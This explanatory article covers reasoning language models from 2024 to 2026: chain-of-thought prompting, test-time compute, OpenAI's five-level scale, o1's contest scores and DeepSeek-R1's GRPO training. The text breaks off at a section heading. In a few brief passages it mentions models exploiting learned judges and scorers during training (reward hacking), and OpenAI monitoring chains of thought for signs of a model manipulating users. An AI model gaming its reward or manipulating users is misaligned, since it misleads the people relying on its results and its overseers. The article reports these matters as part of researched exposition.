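# Reasoning models and the claim of human-level problem solving, from 2024 to 2026

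## From chat models to reasoning models, and what "human-level problem solving" was said to mean

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out its working at length before it answers. In July 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, told its staff that it called this stage of progress "Reasoners", meaning systems capable of human-level problem solving. In September it released a preview of o1, the first widely used reasoning model, and other developers soon built similar ones. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then said that o1 had reached the "Reasoners" stage. Judging that claim requires some knowledge of how these models work and of what "human-level problem solving" meant, which OpenAI explained in two quite different ways.

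### How a chat model produces an answer

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Repeating this a few hundred times produces a paragraph.

The model learns to do this from a very large body of text, by predicting each next token and adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, when the prediction is poor. The result is a base model, which developers turn into a chat model by tuning it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The usual example is GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in the summer of 2024. Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* described GPT-4o as answering immediately and composing its response as it goes.

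This limits the model on hard questions, because each round uses roughly the same amount of computation whatever the question. If the first token of the reply has to be the answer to a four-step problem, the model must do all four steps in one round, without writing down intermediate results as a person would.

### Chain of thought

A chain of thought is the intermediate text a model writes while working on a problem, and it serves as scrap paper. Each step the model writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), a survey, mentions earlier work by Nye and colleagues on "scratchpads", in which models wrote down intermediate computations, mainly for programs. The version that caught on came from Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), they put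 a few worked examples in front of the question and let the model imitate them.

In one illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the prompt contained an example with only a final answer, the model answered 27. When the example included the working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. On GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems, eight worked examples raised the score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 17.9% to 56.9%. The previous best was 55%, from a model trained specifically for the task.

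The gain appeared only in large models. The 8-billion-parameter version of PaLM did slightly worse with a chain of thought (4.1%) than without (4.9%), and Wei and colleagues found that small models tended to write fluent but illogical working. They also used LaMDA, another Google model, to test why the method helped. It solved 6.5% of the GSM8K problems with no working and 14.3% with a chain of thought. When it wrote a row of dots instead, as long as the equation the problem called for, it solved 6.4%. When it gave its answer before its working, it solved 6.1%. So the content of the steps matters, and they have to come before the answer. The dots only partly control for extra computation, though, because an equation is much shorter than a full chain of thought.

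Later in 2022, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues) showed that the worked examples were optional. It added "Let's think step by step" before the answer, then used a second prompt to extract the final result. This raised the GSM8K score of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, from 10.4% to 40.7%, but lowered its score on a test of commonsense questions from 68.8% to 64.6%.

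Neither group changed the model's parameters. The model could already produce useful step-by-step working, presumably because its training text contained a good deal of it, and the prompt elicited it. But a prompt cannot make the working better than the model's training allows.

Reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, changes the model's habits. If the model attempts the apple problem many times, some chains of thought might end in 9 and others in 27. An automatic check compares each final answer with the known one and rewards the chains that match, a signal researchers call a verifiable reward. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in those chains become more probable. Over many problems in mathematics and programming, this reinforces whatever tends to lead to right answers, such as splitting a problem up, checking a result, or dropping an approach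 that has stalled, without a person having to demonstrate it.

Checking only the final answer also rewards faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right result. When Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought from LaMDA that had reached the correct answer, they found two that had done so by coincidence. Developers differ in how they carry out the training, and OpenAI did not disclose most of its method for o1. For users, the visible change was that the model wrote out the steps without being asked, and at much greater length.

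### Two ways to spend computation on an answer

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, not during training. A developer can allocate it in two ways.

One is a longer chain of thought. A model asked for 17 × 24 might write 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408, and then check that 408 ÷ 24 = 17. The extra tokens build on the earlier ones, so the fourth step can reveal a mistake in the second.

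The other way is to make more attempts. The model answers the apple problem five separate times, with no attempt drawing on another, gets 9, 9, 27, 9 and 3, and submits 9 because it came up most often. This also works well. Taking the most common answer over many attempts raised PaLM's GSM8K score from 56.9% to 74.4%, according to the comparison in Kojima and colleagues.

When a model makes several attempts at a problem, there are several ways to score it, and they can give very different numbers for the same model. Suppose each attempt is independent and every wrong attempt gives the same wrong answer. The chances of success are then as follows.

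| Scoring rule | If each attempt is right 40% of the time | If each attempt is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 40% | 60% |
| Most common answer of five | 32% | 68% |
| At least one of five right | 92% | 99% |

Voting selects the answer the model gives most often, even if it is wrong. In practice wrong answers often scatter, so a vote can succeed even when most attempts fail. The last row gives a generous score, because it counts a success even if nobody could have told which of the five answers to hand in. The first measure, called pass@1 in the technical literature, is the one applied to a person sitting an exam. The second is called cons@64 when there are 64 attempts, and the third is called pass@k for k attempts.

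### OpenAI's five levels

At a company meeting on 9 July 2024, OpenAI showed its staff a five-level scale meant to track progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system that can do most things at least as well as people. Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* made the scale public two days later, with explanations from a company spokesperson. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* gave the definitions of the levels from an OpenAI document that Bloomberg had reproduced.

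| Level | Name | Definition in the document | Explanation in Bloomberg's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | AI with conversational language | AI of the kind available in 2024 |
| 2 | Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Basic problem-solving on a par with a person with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3 | Agents | Systems that can take actions | AI that can spend several days acting for a user |
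| 4 | Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | AI that can come up with new innovations |
| 5 | Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | The same |

The two versions of level two differ greatly. The document's version sets no limit on the problems and does not specify which humans. The spokesperson's version makes the standard harder by comparing the system to someone with a doctorate, but easier by limiting the problems to "basic" ones and taking away the person's tools. A doctorate in chemistry helps a lot with a hard chemistry problem but not much with a basic problem in another field, so a system could meet the spokesperson's standard while falling well short of what most people would take the document to mean.

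It is also unclear whether the ban on tools extends to the system. Tools can change scores considerably. When Wei and colleagues used a calculator to redo the arithmetic in the models' chains of thought, LaMDA's score on one set of word problems rose from 57.9% to 69.3%, while the stronger PaLM's rose only from 93.3% to 93.5%.

At the July meeting, OpenAI's executives said the company was at level one and "on the cusp" of level two. They also demonstrated a research project built on GPT-4. An unnamed person familiar with the discussion said OpenAI thought the project showed skills that rise to human-like reasoning. Coverage of the scale tended to conflate "human-like", which describes how a system works, with "human-level", which describes how good its results are. OpenAI called the scale a work in progress, planned to collect feedback from employees, investors and its board, and said it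 might adjust the levels.

Critics soon objected that the term was vague. Axios suggested that companies like OpenAI might just be moving their "hand-waving from one set of words to another", since human-level problem solving could be as hard to specify as AGI. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, pointed out that AGI was not on the list and that the company had a commercial reason to be careful with the term, because under its structure at the time, the board decided when OpenAI had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licences did not cover such a system. The objection seems right about the July wording, which did not specify a test, a group of people or the conditions for both. Vagueness is less of a problem in principle, because specifying these would make "human-level" something that can be checked.

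### What Altman claimed for o1

Altman placed o1 on the scale within a week of its release. At a T-Mobile investor event in San Francisco on 18 September 2024, he said that its reasoning took OpenAI from the first level to the beginning of the second, Axios reported. He compared o1 with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and told the audience to expect large improvements. He said the step from level one to level two "took a while", but that level two would make level three possible relatively quickly. McKay (2024), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's o1 Models Will Accelerate the Path*, quotes him on OpenAI's motive: "We knew what we really wanted was systems that could reason." At the launch the week before, he had been more guarded, calling o1 "still flawed, still limited".

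By 1 October the claim was stronger. At DevDay, OpenAI's conference for developers, its chief product officer, Kevin Weil, asked Altman how close they were to AGI. Altman answered that OpenAI was trying to stop using the term, which had become overloaded, and ran through the five levels instead. "I think we clearly got to level two", he said, according to the transcript in Latent Space's *Building AGI in Real Time (OpenAI Dev Day 2024)* (2024), and he named o1 as the model that did it. He called o1 very smart but said that it did not feel "AGI-like in a few important ways". The recording was poor and the transcripts are machine-made. In one, Altman says o1 can do impressive "Python tasks"; in another, the phrase is "cognitive tasks", which fits the context better.

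The claim changed from "the beginning of" level two to "clearly" level two in thirteen days, while the model on the market stayed the same. Altman said in his DevDay answer that "the definitions really matter" at this point, but he cited no test or comparison group. OpenAI had published scores for o1, mainly on mathematics and programming contests and on science questions. He did not say which of these, if any, marked the threshold.

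### A scale with percentiles

In November 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had already proposed a more exact scale. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades a system separately on performance, meaning how well it does a task, and generality, meaning how many tasks it does that well. An "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at least the 90th, and "Exceptional" (originally "Virtuoso") at least the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

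The word "skilled" limits the comparison to people who have the relevant ability. For English writing, that means adults who are literate and fluent in English. Someone who can solve a differential equation is far above the median adult in mathematics but may be ordinary among people who have studied the subject. To earn a rating as a general system, a model has to reach the threshold on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged ChatGPT and its rivals "Competent" at short essays and simple coding but only "Emerging" at mathematics and factual accuracy, and therefore "Emerging" overall.

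This is clearly better than a two-word definition, and it shows what OpenAI's phrase leaves out, since "human-level" could mean the 50th percentile or the 99th. But Morris and colleagues did not supply a test. They left open which tasks to include and what share of them a system must pass, and said that whether the people in the comparison can use tools may have to depend on the task. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) says the link between percentiles and levels also needs to be specified further. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to classing every system as either "narrow" or "general", and proposed five grades of generality instead.

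Google DeepMind returned to the problem in March 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which proposes comparing systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Both would get the same tasks, instructions and tools. On any specialist subject, this is a much lower bar than a doctorate. The paper also separates reasoning from problem solving, which OpenAI's scale merged when it named a level "Reasoners" and defined it by problem solving. It defines reasoning as drawing valid conclusions by logical principles, and problem solving as finding effective solutions, which relies on reasoning, planning and learning during the task.

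### Four meanings of the phrase

In its simplest sense, "human-level problem solving" means that a model scores as well as a stated group of people on the same test. The group's score is the human baseline, and how informative the claim is depends on who was in the group and the conditions they worked under. This version of the claim is the easiest to check, and the one developers can announce on the day of a release.

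A stronger meaning is matching human ability on unfamiliar problems. Models learn from enormous amounts of text, which may include the test questions or close copies of them. This is called contamination, and it means a high score may reflect recall. Burnell and colleagues therefore want a held-out set, meaning test questions that developers have never had access to, and an independent audit of the results. Even a clean test may resemble the model's training problems so closely that it is a poor measure of ability on a new kind of problem.

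"Human-level problem solving" can also mean equal results for similar effort or cost. A model that needs 64 attempts, or hours of computation, to match what a person does in one sitting has matched only the result, not the effort or cost. Burnell and colleagues measure speed separately from ability, partly because speed depends on hardware, but they note that a system that fixes a bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours. On many questions, though, the model is faster and cheaper than an expert.

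Finally, the phrase can mean that a model reasons the way humans do. Morris and colleagues exclude this sense because they think a definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it. Others consider it essential. *LLMs as verification oracles for Solidity* (2025), a paper on using language models to check blockchain programs, states as background, without testing it, that at their core such models "do not reason in the human sense". High scores cannot settle whether a model reasons like a human. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, ranks at the 99th percentile or above on Morris and colleagues' scale, but it played by searching through millions of positions a second, which no human player does.

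## OpenAI o1 on mathematics and programming contests

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) published o1's scores on 12 September, six days before Altman first placed the model on the five-level scale. It relied heavily on contests for gifted students and competitive programmers. Contests make convenient tests because the problems are hard, software can check the answers, and many people have worked on the same problems under known conditions. But the announcement gives three scores for o1 on one mathematics exam, from 74% to 93%, and three for a specially trained version at one programming olympiad, from 156 points to 362. How strongly any of these scores supports a claim of "human-level problem solving" depends on how OpenAI obtained it.

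### What OpenAI disclosed and withheld

OpenAI said it trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning on the model's chain of thought, and that o1 learned to correct its mistakes through this training.

Two charts in the announcement show o1's accuracy on the mathematics exam rising with computation, one with the amount OpenAI used for reinforcement learning and the other with test-time compute. Both have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each equal step multiplies the computation by the same factor. As an invented example, if going from 1 unit of computation to 10 adds 15 points of accuracy, going from 10 to 100 adds roughly another 15 but costs ten times as much. The gain per dollar therefore falls quickly. The test-time chart still mattered to developers because it meant they could improve a finished model's answers by paying for more computation on the questions that needed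 it.

OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the training problems, the size of the model or the amount of computation. Outsiders had no detailed description of how to train such a model until the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method in January 2025. OpenAI's announcement included a few raw chains of thought from o1-preview, but users saw only a summary written by a model. OpenAI mainly argued that it might want to monitor the chains, for example for signs that the model was manipulating the user. It said this would work only if it did not train the model to make the chains presentable, and it did not want to show users unfiltered text. It also cited competitive advantage, presumably because rivals could have trained their own models on the chains.

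The public could not yet use o1, the model with the best scores. The o1-preview model that OpenAI released that day solved 44.6% of the problems on the mathematics exam with one attempt each, compared with 74.4% for o1.

### One exam, three scores

The exam is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which Bajnok (2024), director of the programme that runs it, describes in *Engaging Students Through Math Competitions*. About 6,000 students qualify through earlier multiple-choice contests, and they have three hours to solve 15 problems. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. A program can mark the answers by comparing numbers, but nobody checks the reasoning behind them. The median student solves between four and six problems, according to *AIME*, a results page from Vals AI, a company that tests models.

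On the 2024 exams, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems (1.8 out of 15). With one attempt per problem, o1 averaged 74% (11.1). It reached 83% (12.5) when OpenAI submitted the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% (13.9) when OpenAI submitted the answer that a learned scoring function ranked highest among 1,000 attempts.

A hypothetical 15-problem exam shows how the same model can get all three scores. Suppose the model solves each of ten problems in 95% of attempts, each of two others in 60%, and each of the remaining three in 13%. With one attempt per problem, it would solve an average of 10 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.60 + 3 × 0.13 ≈ 11.1 problems.

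With voting over 64 attempts, the right answer is almost certain to win on the ten easy problems and very likely to win on the two middling ones. Even if all the wrong attempts at a middling problem gave the same answer, the right answer would win about 95% of the time. On a hard problem, only about 8 of the 64 attempts are right. Those eight votes can still win if the other 56 are spread over dozens of different numbers, but they lose if 20 of the 56 make the same tempting mistake.

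A learned scoring function is a model, or part of one, trained to estimate how good an answer is. OpenAI did not describe the one it used. About 130 of 1,000 attempts at a hard problem in the invented exam are right, so a perfect scorer would always pick a right answer. An imperfect one sometimes gives a wrong answer the highest score.

| Problems in the invented exam | One attempt | Vote of 64 | Perfect scorer, 1,000 attempts |
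|---|---|---|---|
| Ten, each solved 95% of the time | 9.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Two, each solved 60% of the time | 1.2 | About 2 | 2 |
| Three, each solved 13% of the time | 0.4 | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Total out of 15 | 11.1 | About 12 to 15 | 15 |
| o1's actual result | 11.1 | 12.5 | 13.9 (real scorer) |

Voting and ranking make a model more reliable on problems it can already solve some of the time. They do nothing for a problem on which every attempt fails. This is probably why GPT-4o gained so little from voting: in the announcement's appendix, 64 attempts raised its score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. (Neither number matches the 12% in the main text, a discrepancy too small to affect the comparison with o1.)

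### When extra attempts can replace a larger model

A month before the announcement, Snell, Lee and colleagues at Berkeley and Google DeepMind studied the same limits on a weaker model, a version of Google's PaLM 2. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), they used 500 problems from MATH, a collection of high-school competition questions, and sorted them into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts. Simply asking models to correct themselves had mostly failed in earlier work, so they trained one version of the model to revise its answers and another to score each step of a solution.

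Revising an answer worked best on easy problems, where the first attempt was often nearly right. Harder problems called for a mixture of revisions and fresh starts. The standard approach is to generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score. Snell and colleagues matched its performance with as little as a quarter of the computation by choosing the method according to difficulty.

They also found that a search can rely too much on its scorer. On easy problems, one search method did worse as its budget grew, because it found solutions that scored well only because of flaws in the scorer. Some of these ended in repetitive filler, and others were only one or two steps long. When used on its own, the revising model changed about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones at the next revision.

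Snell and colleagues then asked whether a developer with a fixed budget should buy a larger model or let a small one compute for longer. Training a model with N parameters on a given number of tokens takes about 6 × N × (training tokens) operations, and generating text takes about 2 × N × (generated tokens). A model M times larger multiplies both costs by M. For the same total, the small model can therefore multiply its computation per answer by

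M + 3 × (training tokens ÷ generated tokens) × (M − 1).

They compared their model with one about 14 times larger. If the developer expects to generate 0.16 tokens for every token of training text, then under the formula the small model can use about 258 times as much compute on each answer. If the developer expects to generate 22, as a popular service might, the factor falls to about 16.

With light use, or on easy and medium problems, the small model with extra computation generally did better than the larger model. With heavy use or hard problems, the larger model was usually the better choice, and on the hardest problems no method of using test-time compute helped much. Later work has mostly supported the view that the best method depends on the case. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, tested eight open models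 on four sets of reasoning problems and found no method that was always best, although the best achievable score kept rising with the amount of compute. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reported that a 7-billion-parameter model could beat o1 on MATH problems and the 2024 AIME with a well-chosen search method and scorer.

OpenAI's result went beyond this line of work because o1's success rate on a single attempt was much higher than GPT-4o's. o1 solved problems that GPT-4o could not have solved with any amount of voting over its answers. It is hard to tell from the announcement how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, because OpenAI did not reveal whether the two models had the same base.

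### Codeforces and the informatics olympiad

To test programming, OpenAI simulated contests from Codeforces, a website where programmers compete live and receive ratings that work like Elo ratings in chess. If competitor A has rating R_A and competitor B has R_B, the chance that A finishes ahead is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)). GPT-4o's rating of 808 put it in the 11th percentile of human competitors, and o1's rating of 1,673 put it in the 89th. At those ratings, GPT-4o would finish ahead of o1 about once in 146 contests.

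OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) later reported that a problem counted as solved if any of ten submissions passed the full set of tests. Human competitors can also resubmit, but during the contest they see only the results of preliminary tests. OpenAI considered the model's advantage small, because the preliminary tests are usually strong and the model seldom needed many tries.

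The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is harder to enter because each country selects a small team of school students. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) explains the scoring. The contest has six problems worth 100 points each. Each problem is divided into subtasks, so a contestant who solves only an easier version still earns part of the points. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem. About half of the contestants receive medals, and roughly one in twelve receives gold.

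For the 2024 olympiad, OpenAI trained o1 further on programming and called the result o1-ioi. It competed live under the same limits as the human contestants, with ten hours in total and 50 submissions per problem. The system wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask. To choose a few to submit, it generated random test inputs, grouped programs that gave the same outputs, and ranked the groups with a learned scorer and other checks. It submitted programs from the top groups, starting with the hardest subtasks.

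o1-ioi scored 213 points, which placed it in the 49th percentile, roughly the cutoff for a bronze medal. If OpenAI had submitted 50 programs at random, the average score would have been 156, so the selection procedure added nearly 60 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the score was 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold. o1-ioi could therefore write programs good enough for a gold medal, but its selection procedure missed many of them.

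### Which figure compares fairly with a contestant

The 83% and 93% on the AIME are legitimate results for the whole system, since neither the vote nor the scorer used the correct answers. A student can likewise try several approaches on scratch paper and hand in whichever answer looks best, but cannot look at the answer key. The 362 points at the olympiad are not comparable with a contestant's score, because the official grader was used to select the programs, testing up to 10,000 per problem and counting the best.

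In Vals AI's tests, o1 wrote about 11,000 tokens per AIME problem, at a price of $60 per million tokens. At that rate, a 15-problem exam costs about $10 for one attempt, $640 for 64 attempts and $10,000 for 1,000 attempts. OpenAI ran o1 at its highest setting, so its own costs may have been higher.

The single-attempt score of 74% therefore seems the best one to compare with a student's. It is far above the median of four to six problems, but it would probably not have put o1 among the very best students. On the 2025 exam, the top 1% of participants scored 84.4%, or 12.7 problems, according to *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), a project that tests models on new mathematics contests. OpenAI opens its announcement by saying that o1 places among the top 500 students in the United States. That ranking is based on the 13.9 problems o1 solved with 1,000 attempts at each,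 but the opening does not mention the attempts.

The fair score to use for the olympiad is 213, because OpenAI earned it live and under the rules, although no student writes thousands of programs for a problem. If contestants are the comparison group, that result, at the 49th percentile, falls just short of "Competent" on the scale Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed, and o1's 89th percentile on Codeforces falls just short of "Expert". Contestants are much better at such problems than most adults or most people with doctorates. Compared with contestants, o1's results fit Altman's earlier phrase, "the beginning of" level two, better than his later "clearly".

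### Objections to the contest scores

The 2024 AIME problems had been public for months when OpenAI published its scores, and the announcement does not describe any check for contamination. Concern about contamination was justified for the field as a whole. Balunovic and colleagues compared many models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 exams, using the distribution of students' scores to adjust for difficulty. A model should reach about the same student percentile in both years, but many did better than expected on the 2024 exam, often by 10% to 20%, and one by about 40%.

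But contamination cannot explain most of o1's lead. Vals AI tested o1 on the 2024 and 2025 exams combined, and it scored 71.5% with single attempts, against 12% to 14% for versions of GPT-4o. If o1 scored 74.4% on the 2024 half, as it did in OpenAI's test, it must have scored about 68.5% on the 2025 half. Balunovic and colleagues found eight of the 30 problems from 2025 online in similar form, though these were mostly easier ones that did not affect their overall results. On another contest, held in February 2025, models released before September 2024 scored less than 10%, and scores rose sharply with o1 and its successors. Contamination is even less of a concern for the programming results, because OpenAI tested Codeforces problems that appeared after its training data ended, and o1-ioi worked on the olympiad problems during the contest itself.

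Contests are also a narrow sample of problem solving. The problems are short and self-contained, someone has already solved them, and a program can check the result. Training with verifiable rewards works best under these conditions, so a model trained that way should look especially strong on contests. ARC Prize, which runs a test based on visual puzzles, tried o1-preview soon after its release and was struck by how modest its score was beside the AIME and olympiad results. But OpenAI had obtained those results with stronger versions of the model, so the comparison may exaggerate the contrast. Outside contests, OpenAI also reported results on GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, but these are multiple-choice and just as self-contained.

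OpenAI replies that the skills carry over to practical work. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports that o1-preview beat GPT-4o by about ten points on 65 project-style coding tasks, and that o1 gained another three, reaching 63.9%. On a set of 500 real software faults, o1-preview beat GPT-4o by about eight points, and o1 added nearly nine more. These gains are real but small next to the 65-point jump on the AIME. The objection therefore has some force, because the models improved at everyday programming by less than their contest scores suggested.

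In the announcement, OpenAI reported that it had asked human trainers to compare anonymous answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o to difficult open-ended requests. The trainers strongly preferred o1-preview for data analysis, programming and mathematics, but did not prefer it on some natural language tasks. OpenAI concluded that the model was "not well-suited for all use cases". Preferences between pieces of writing would be weak evidence about problem solving if level two covered only problems with definite answers, but OpenAI's definition did not include that restriction.

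### From o1 to the contests of 2026

OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, soon made the elaborate selection procedure built for o1-ioi unnecessary. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports tests of early versions of o3 on the same olympiad problems. OpenAI drew 1,024 attempts per problem and submitted the 50 that used the most computation. With this crude rule, the model earned 395.64 points, well above the gold threshold of about 360. It had learned during training to check its work by writing a slow but simple program, running it on small cases and comparing the results with those of its fast program.

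On Codeforces, o3 reached a rating of 2,724, which would place it among the top 200 active competitors. That rating still depended on ranking many attempts. On one problem, only 6 of 1,162 attempts were correct, but the scorer ranked a correct one first. On another, 7 were correct, but none of the ten submissions passed. The best competitors solved more than 85% of problems, well ahead of o3.

The AIME has since stopped being useful for comparing the best models. When Vals AI retired its version in April 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 98.1%, and o1 was 53rd. Vals AI's scores are averages of single attempts, so the earlier doubts about voting and ranking no longer apply. Balunovic and colleagues had already measured 95% for OpenAI's GPT-5 on the 2025 exam, also with single attempts and well above the top 1% of students. The price has also fallen. GPT OSS 120B, an OpenAI model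 that anyone can download, scored 92.6% in Vals AI's tests at about one cent per problem, compared with about 66 cents for o1.

OpenAI's systems took longer to succeed in programming contests than in mathematics. In September 2025, one solved all 12 problems at the world finals for university teams within the five-hour limit (The Decoder, *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*). Also in 2025, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak narrowly beat an OpenAI model at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo, in a division where contestants look for the best solution to an open-ended task (Understanding AI, *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*). In 2026, OpenAI entered a system in the division for problems with exact solutions, where it solved all five problems and finished ahead of every human finalist.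 This was an exhibition match at an event that OpenAI sponsored (The Decoder, *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*).

In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) combined GPT OSS 120B with large-scale sampling and selection, making it the first open-weight model to reach gold level on the 2025 informatics olympiad problems. In August 2026, Ficek and colleagues ran a system from the chip company NVIDIA on the new problems during the contest, with the same time limits and internet restrictions as the contestants and 50 submissions per problem. It scored 535.4 out of 600. The best of nearly 400 human contestants, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). The organisers did not supervise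 NVIDIA's run, so its result is unofficial.

Models still score much higher in this contest with many attempts than with one. On the 2025 problems, the general version of NVIDIA's model scored 304 with a single program per problem. It scored 502 when the system generated up to 200 programs in each of five rounds, submitted ten per round and used the scores to guide the next round. Ficek and colleagues compared ten models, including two of their own, on single attempts. The best, GLM 5.2, earned about 396 points, below the 438.3 needed for a gold medal.

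## DeepSeek-R1 and what reinforcement learning adds

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with scores similar to o1's, and described its training in a preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Guo, Yang and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), in Nature that September. An outside researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* called the model "quite influential" in the field. R1 also intensified a dispute over whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve problems that were beyond it or only makes it solve reliably what it could already solve occasionally.

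### One training step of R1-Zero

DeepSeek first built R1-Zero, an experimental model trained with reinforcement learning alone, without any worked examples of reasoning. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for any one token. DeepSeek used a short template to instruct the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another, but included no advice on how to reason.

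Each training step uses 32 questions, and the model writes 16 answers to each. A program then gives a verifiable reward to each mathematical answer that matches the known one and to each piece of code that passes its tests. A second reward, with equal weight, goes to answers that use the markers correctly. Nothing checks the reasoning itself. Guo and colleagues did not use a second model as the judge because they had seen models learn to exploit such judges during long training, a problem known as reward hacking.

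DeepSeek's method centers on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer only with the other answers to the same question. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If four answers in a group all use the markers correctly, they get the same format reward, which cancels out when the mean is subtracted. If only the first answer is right, the accuracy rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √((0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) ÷ 4) ≈ 0.433. The right answer has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 ÷ 0.433 ≈ −0.58.

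| Right answers in a group of four | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

Training therefore strongly reinforces a rare correct answer and strongly discourages a rare wrong one. When every answer to a question is wrong, there is no better answer to reinforce, so the model learns nothing about how to solve it.

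### The GRPO objective

The last part of the step changes the model's parameters so as to increase this quantity:

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) × Σᵢ ( min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ) − β × Dᵢ ) ]

where ρᵢ = π_θ(oᵢ|q) ÷ π_old(oᵢ|q), Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) ÷ std(r), and Dᵢ = xᵢ − ln(xᵢ) − 1 with xᵢ = π_ref(oᵢ|q) ÷ π_θ(oᵢ|q).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| J(θ) | The objective, as a function of the model's parameters θ |
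| E | Average over questions and over the groups of answers sampled for them |
| q, oᵢ | A question, and the i-th answer to it |
| G | Number of answers in a group (16 for R1-Zero); Σᵢ adds up over them |
| π_θ, π_old | Probability of an answer under the model being updated, and under the version that wrote the answer |
| ρᵢ | How many times more probable the answer has become since the model wrote it |
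| rᵢ, Aᵢ | The answer's reward and its advantage |
| clip, ε | clip keeps ρᵢ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε; ε sets how wide that range is |
| Dᵢ, π_ref | A penalty for drifting from a reference model, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 steps |
| β | Weight of that penalty (0.001 for R1-Zero) |

When the model writes its answers, every ρᵢ is 1. The four advantages in the example add up to zero, so J is zero too. Suppose an update makes the right answer 15% more probable and each wrong answer 10% less probable. J then rises to (1.15 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.90 × 0.58) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.11 before the penalty, which subtracts less than 0.00001.

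If ε is 0.2, the term for the right answer stops growing once the answer is 20% more probable than before, which keeps the model from changing too much because of a few samples. The limit matters because DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and spread them over 16 updates, so by the last update the model differed slightly from the one that had generated them. For the first reinforcement learning stage of the full R1, Guo and colleagues set ε to 10, a far looser limit. They found that a tight limit cut off learning for many tokens, while too loose a limit could make training unstable.

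Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method, usually needs a second network, similar in size to the model being trained, to predict the reward from a partial answer. This prediction is hard when later steps in a long chain of thought may reverse earlier conclusions. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses the mean reward of a group of answers instead, which saves memory and computation. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that PPO came close to GRPO on mathematics problems after careful tuning, so GRPO's advantage seems to be mainly practical.

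### What changed over 10,400 steps

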